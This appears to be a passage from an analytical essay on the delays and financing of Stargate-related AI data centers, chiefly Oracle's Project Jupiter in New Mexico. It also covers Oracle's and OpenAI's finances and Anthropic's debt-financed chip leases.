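- **The route crosses state land.** New Mexico's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused permission in March and again in July. Stan (2026), in *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*, quotes her objection that the project would bring "no significant benefits for state lands". Transwestern told federal regulators that it had no viable alternative route.
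- **The fast track failed.** Staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves interstate pipelines, protested in April that the application lacked a sign-off from the state's historic preservation office. Transwestern missed the deadline to fix this, and FERC opened a full review in May.

Transwestern now gives February 1, 2027, as the in-service date. The land commissioner's decision may not be final, because the Supreme Court ruled in *PennEast v. New Jersey* (2021) that a company with federal approval for a pipeline can condemn state-owned land. That makes the federal review more important, but New Mexico's attorney general has challenged it as "inadequate", according to *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review* (Bowling, 2026).

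Gentin (2026), in *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*, reports that Oracle is considering trucks as a stopgap, as it has used them at a Salt Lake City data center for over a year. Trucks could supply a first building but hardly the whole campus. The pipeline would carry up to 400 million cubic feet a day, and a tanker of liquefied gas holds the equivalent of less than a million, so replacing the pipeline's full capacity would take more than 400 deliveries a day.

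The air permit has also slipped again. New Mexico's Supreme Court, which had frozen the process, unanimously lifted its stay in September (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). In October the press published emails showing that independent modeling had found more pollution than the developers predicted. Oracle then promised to cut emissions by more than 30% (Heatmap News, 2026, *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case*). In early November the developers waived a November 23 deadline for the state's decision, while regulators sought to postpone the hearing planned for December 7 (Willis, 2026, *Project Jupiter developer waives air permit deadline*). This was the first time the developers themselves had asked for a delay (Gentin, 2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*).

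Oracle nevertheless maintains that the project "remains on our planned schedule", a statement it made in September on the day its force majeure notice became public. Wheatley explains that the notice would let Oracle delay payments if the campus misses its 2028 target, and that Oracle is not trying to leave the deal. Whether the project is on schedule depends on the schedule:

| Who gave the date | Date | What should happen by then |
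| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers' early public schedule | Q4 2026 | Operations begin |
| Oracle, June 2026 | First half of 2027 | Delivery to the customer |
| Target reported in September 2026 | 2028 | Campus comes online |
| Epoch AI, July 2026 | End of 2028 | Whole campus complete |
| SemiAnalysis, June 2026 | 2029 | First power |

The last two estimates are further apart than they look, since Epoch expects the campus to be complete before SemiAnalysis expects it to have any power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) starts from a stormwater permit, which has construction finishing at the end of 2027, and adds a year to be cautious. The permit is reasonable evidence of when the buildings will be ready, but weak evidence of when they will have gas. SemiAnalysis based its date on the pipeline filings, so its estimate deserves more weight here.

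Oracle's June date looks unachievable. Crews had not started on the power plant by mid-October (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*), and the developers still lacked an air permit in November. The site could still get its first power in 2028 if the pipeline opens in 2027, because the developers could switch on Bloom's modular fuel cells in stages. The whole campus seems unlikely to be complete by the end of 2028.

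### Does local opposition stop real projects?

SemiAnalysis accepts that local opponents helped delay Project Jupiter, but thinks such cases are rare. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that opposition usually stops projects that had no equipment orders, grid agreement or capacity due in 2026.

Their best evidence concerns moratoriums, which freeze new construction permits while a government studies the effects of data centers. By April 2026, lawmakers in at least 12 states had filed moratorium bills, and at least four Indiana counties had enacted freezes. SemiAnalysis's database listed at most early-stage projects in any of those places. Maine came closest to a statewide ban before its governor vetoed it, but developers had planned less than 5 MW of data center capacity there.

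This is a good argument about 2026. A moratorium on new permits rarely affects a half-finished building, so it probably would not change a forecast for the end of the same year. The effect should come later, when companies look for land for campuses they want to open in 2028 and beyond. SpaceX's plans and the later years of Aschenbrenner's forecast both depend on sites where construction has not started.

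Communities with Stargate sites have also opposed data centers. Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centers, and residents have fought the Michigan campus, as Epoch AI notes. Neither has stopped a Stargate site so far, but it is unclear how much room the Lordstown ban leaves SoftBank to expand there.

The New Jersey site is a more direct counterexample. DataOne secured 400 MW of engines for it from a maker of cruise ship engines, but Cleanview reports that repeated attempts to get the necessary air permit have failed. If the plant cannot qualify for a minor-source permit, the developer would have to apply for a major-source permit, which would take years. The developer had a customer and had begun construction, as at Project Jupiter. On-site power seems to make projects more vulnerable to opposition, because it gives opponents an air permit, and sometimes a pipeline, to challenge.

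### What the federal government can speed up

AI companies and their allies want the federal government to remove many of these obstacles. In *Build AI in America* (2025), Anthropic, the developer of Claude and a competitor of OpenAI, asked the government to open federal land to data centers, shorten environmental reviews and speed up grid connections. It argued that the American AI industry would need at least 50 GW of capacity by 2028, and expected developers to need a 5 GW data center to train a single leading model that year. That is nearly twice the facility power of the largest site Epoch projects for 2028. Anthropic would benefit from cheaper and faster power, so its estimates are not neutral.

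The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has proposed "special compute zones", where the government would coordinate permits and power supply for clusters of 5 GW or more. The aim is to do this slow work once for a large area instead of separately for each developer.

The Trump administration has adopted parts of this program. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to simplify environmental reviews for large data centers and to offer federal sites. In October Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to write rules for connecting large customers to the transmission grid. By the autumn of 2026 Congress was considering a bipartisan permitting bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. Heatmap News used the example of Project Jupiter to ask whether the bill would help big data centers at all.

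Federal action could only partly help Project Jupiter. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, has expedited its review of the pipeline, according to Construction Owners. A faster FERC review would help more, especially if federal approval allowed Transwestern to cross state land. But New Mexico's regulators decide on the air permit.

### China has the opposite problem

Supporters of faster permitting often cite China. According to Anthropic's 2025 report, China added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in the previous year, compared with several dozen GW in the United States. These totals cover all uses of electricity, and much of China's new capacity is wind and solar, which on average produce well below their maximum. Even so, the gap is large enough that electricity is unlikely to limit Chinese data centers.

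Chips limit China more than power does. American export controls restrict its access to the most advanced chips, and its own manufacturers have struggled to match them in quality or quantity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 study of Huawei's Horinger site under China's "compute gap". Plentiful electricity can partly make up for this, since a company can run more chips that are less efficient, but only if it can get enough of them. An American developer may have chips it can't power because a pipeline is delayed, while a Chinese developer is more likely to have too few chips to use the power available.

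## The case that the money may run short

Oracle's New Mexico campus needs funding as well as gas and permits, and people have doubted Stargate's funding since the launch. Within a day of the launch, Elon Musk posted on X that the backers "don't actually have the money" and that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured". Altman replied that this was wrong, "as you surely know", and invited Musk to visit the site in Texas. Musk was not a neutral critic, since xAI competes with OpenAI.

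He may have been right about SoftBank's cash in hand that week, but he underestimated what the partners could raise. SoftBank sold its whole stake in Nvidia for $5.8 billion in October 2025, and by the end of that year it and its co-investors had put about $40 billion into OpenAI. Oracle had raised $43 billion in debt by June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and has since sold about $30 billion of shares and $10 billion of bonds. OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to a person familiar with its finances cited in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). It is now unclear whether these companies can keep raising money at this rate until the sites pay for themselves.

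### What 10 GW would cost

In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a typical AI data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of that, and the buildings, cooling, land and everything else for $14 billion. Pricing 10 GW of facility power means converting it to IT power first, for which Epoch's typical ratio is 1.3:

10 GW of facility power ÷ 1.3 = 7.7 GW of IT power

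7.7 GW × $44 billion per GW = about $340 billion

Epoch AI estimates that Abilene was cheaper, at $31.2 billion for 824 MW, or about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At that rate, 7.7 GW would cost about $290 billion. If OpenAI meant 10 GW of IT power, the cost would be $440 billion at the typical rate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information, so 10 GW could use up the whole $500 billion that Son promised. The promised sum looks sufficient on all of these estimates, although Huang's leaves nothing for overruns.

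OpenAI will have to earn more than the construction cost, because chips age quickly and use a lot of electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a site with 1 GW of IT power costs $8.5 billion a year, including running costs and the capital cost spread over the life of the equipment. If the computing equipment lasts only three years, the figure rises to about $13 billion. For 7.7 GW, that is $65 billion to $100 billion a year. The model assumes that a hyperscaler owns the site and runs it on grid power. OpenAI will probably pay more, because it rents from Oracle, which needs a profit, and several of its campuses depend on more expensive on-site power.

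### Who depends on whom

OpenAI's customers pay OpenAI, which pays Oracle for computing capacity. Oracle pays rent to developers such as Crusoe and Vantage, who use it to repay the banks and funds that financed construction. Oracle also has to provide most of the chips, which by Epoch's figures make up about two-thirds of the total cost. If OpenAI paid less than it promised, Oracle would be the first to suffer.

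Scott (2026), in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts*, puts OpenAI's contract with Oracle at $300 billion over five years. That averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's current annualized revenue of about $50 billion. The early payments are presumably much smaller, since most of the capacity doesn't exist yet. The contract is also large for Oracle, making up nearly half of the $664 billion in future revenue that its customers have committed to.

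If a customer's payments fell short, Oracle couldn't just reduce what it pays its own landlord. Its lease at Abilene runs for 15 years, so it would owe rent long after a five-year customer contract had ended or failed. It could offer the chips to other customers, but the chips would be older by then, and the failure of the industry's best-known customer would probably have pushed prices down.

### Oracle's cash and its creditors

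In the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, Oracle generated $32 billion in cash from its operations but spent $55.7 billion on capital expenditure. Its free cash flow, the difference between the two, was minus $23.7 billion. For the quarter from June to August 2026, Oracle (2026) reported operating cash flow of $23 billion and free cash flow of minus $5 billion, which implies capital expenditure of about $28 billion.

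The quarter's big apparent improvement may be partly a matter of timing. Oracle's operating income was only $6.7 billion, so much of the $23 billion probably came from customers paying in advance. Oracle has encouraged such prepayment. In March Fortune (2026) quoted its then finance chief, Doug Kehring, on "the uncoupling of CapEx with capital requirements", meaning that customers would pay for the equipment. By June, customers had prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of hardware under Oracle's large AI contracts. This reduces what Oracle has to borrow, but Oracle can't collect the same money again once the chips are running.

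Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm eMarketer, accepts that demand is real but says in The Star's *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates, raising worries over growing debt* (2026) that the funding question is "getting harder, not easier". Oracle had just forecast capital expenditure of up to $95 billion for fiscal 2027, and its shares fell 8.9% in extended trading, Outlook Business reported. Oracle also said it expected to receive 12% of its contracted revenue within a year and another 34% in the two years after that. More than half would therefore arrive after mid-2029, years after Oracle has to start paying for buildings and chips.

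Lenders have priced in some of this risk. The notes Oracle sold in November 2026 pay between 7% and 8.65%, depending on when they mature, which is high for a large company with rising profits. At those rates, $10 billion of debt adds at least $700 million a year in interest.

### OpenAI's revenue stalls

Oracle's creditors depend on OpenAI's sales, which have recently stopped growing. Forlini, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its internal target. Annualized revenue is income from a recent period scaled up to twelve months. OpenAI would not tell Fortune how it calculates the figure. Investors have reason to ask, because the figure OpenAI gave them in September was nearly $20 billion lower than the one from the month before, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting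 Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026).

OpenAI is also finding it harder to raise money. Landymore, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company set out in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation of more than $1.4 trillion, then cut the target to $20 billion. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* that it had secured about $11 billion by early December.

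Two months of flat revenue are weak evidence of a trend. Landymore (2026) notes in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that they followed a quarter in which revenue grew by 50%, and OpenAI says its enterprise business doubled its annualized revenue in that quarter. With $130 billion, the company can also survive a few bad months, even if it burns the $45 billion in cash it reportedly expects to this year.

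But OpenAI's plans leave little room for a long pause. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, describes a presentation in which OpenAI projected revenue of $350 billion in 2030, compared with about $36 billion in 2026. Revenue would have to grow about 77% a year for four years. Over the whole period, OpenAI expected to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure, and to burn $278 billion in cash even if it met its revenue targets. If it burns $45 billion of that this year and can spend everything on its balance sheet, it would still need roughly another $100 billion by 2030, and more if revenue falls short.

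### Hyperscalers are running out of spare cash

For years the biggest cloud companies could pay for data centers out of their own cash flow, which made them safer builders than OpenAI's partners. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The projection extended growth trends fitted to the three years to March 2026, when capital expenditure grew by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by 23%.

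The dates differ a lot between companies. Oracle had already passed the threshold and Amazon was passing it. On the same trends, Alphabet would reach it in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028. Epoch AI cautions that these are simple extrapolations, which don't account for the possibility that the new data centers will bring in more cash. Starting the cash flow trend at a different quarter also moves the date for the companies combined by up to half a year.

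Amazon's twelve-month free cash flow fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion, even though its operating cash flow rose by 30%, The Next Web (2026) reported. Such a drop doesn't force any of the five hyperscalers to stop building, because all are profitable and can borrow or sell shares, as Alphabet did when it raised $85 billion, according to The Decoder. But a company that relies on outside money can lose it when investors turn against AI, and all five would probably lose it at the same time.

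### Oracle says it has the money

On November 20, 2026, Oracle said publicly that it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI" and that any media reports to the contrary would be wrong. Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, notes that the company did not say which reports it meant and published its denial one minute after the stock market closed. Oracle's shares rose by as much as 3.3% in after-hours trading.

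The statement rests on a plan that Oracle had presented to investors on October 28. EconoTimes reports that Oracle promised to raise no more than $20 billion from the markets for its investments from fiscal 2027 to 2030, half in shares and half in debt, apart from refinancing old debt. Five days later it raised nearly all of that, $9.9 billion from shares sold at $116 each and $10 billion from the notes.

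So Oracle has already used its whole allowance, with more than three years of the period left. The rest of the money has to come from its own operations, customers who prepay or supply their own hardware, and credit from equipment suppliers (vendor financing). Oracle expects free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028, which starts in December 2027, and to reach at least $30 billion in fiscal 2029. The delay at the New Mexico campus could ease the pressure a little, since the force majeure notice may let Oracle postpone some payments there.

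This is a serious plan, and Oracle would lose much credibility if it went back to the markets soon, so a cash crisis that stops work at the Texas sites in 2027 is fairly unlikely. Oracle also expects to hand over Nvidia's newest racks at Shackelford County within weeks, which would put the first chips there well before Epoch's estimate of August 2027. But "fully funded" means that Oracle can build what OpenAI has ordered, and the forecasts for 2028 and 2029 still depend on OpenAI paying for it.

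### How Anthropic borrowed against future revenue

The best evidence that lenders will take this kind of risk comes from a competitor, Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Investors have since committed nearly $50 billion of debt to the project, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

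Most of the debt pays for chips. A company created for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can claim the chips. Broadcom, which profits from the company's purchase of the chips, covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the amount they have at risk is never much more than the value of the hardware they could seize.

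The buildings are financed in a similar way. Five projects with 1.43 GW of IT power have borrowed $15.2 billion against future rent from the cloud company Fluidstack, which will supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack fails to pay.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in AI computing. That conclusion is reasonable for projects that a rich supplier will guarantee, since Anthropic got loans with such a guarantee when it was far smaller than OpenAI is now. Broadcom and its financial partners hope to use the same structure for more than 20 GW through 2028, with OpenAI among the customers.

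Lenders seem to value Broadcom's guarantee highly. The largest part of the chip debt has that guarantee and pays 5.75%. The $4.5 billion without it pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are also last in line for repayment. Oracle's November notes pay rates close to those on the unguaranteed debt. The comparison is rough because the notes have different maturities and were issued later in the year, but lenders don't seem to consider Oracle's promise nearly as safe as Broadcom's. The study also dates from August 2026, before OpenAI lowered its revenue figure. By then, Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown to more than five times its level at the end of 2025, which made lending to AI companies look easier than it may look to a bank considering OpenAI today.

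### Plans dropped, and sites that changed hands

OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW, but by April 2026 it had decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then partnered with Crusoe on the adjacent 900 MW site, Epoch AI reports. A site can therefore go ahead without its announced customer, so OpenAI's finances are a better guide to whether OpenAI will use the buildings than to whether they will be built, at least while other companies are short of capacity. In a general downturn, there might be no other company to take OpenAI's place.

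Two Stargate projects abroad had halted by June 2026, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026). OpenAI announced Stargate Norway in July 2025, with 230 MW near Narvik and a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Stargate UK followed in September, with up to 8,000 chips planned for early 2026 and room to grow to 31,000. OpenAI said it paused the British project because of energy costs and regulation. High energy prices make a site less profitable, which is a reason to build elsewhere, but they don't show that OpenAI had run out of money.

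Money is more clearly the problem for a project in Kenya that is not part of Stargate. MEED reports that the $1 billion plan by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 stalled after talks broke down over whether the government would guarantee payments for the project's capacity.

OpenAI's two largest foreign projects were not on MEED's list of halted sites. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced 1 GW of capacity in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 MW due in 2026. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to take 100 MW from the Tata group in India, which could grow to 1 GW.
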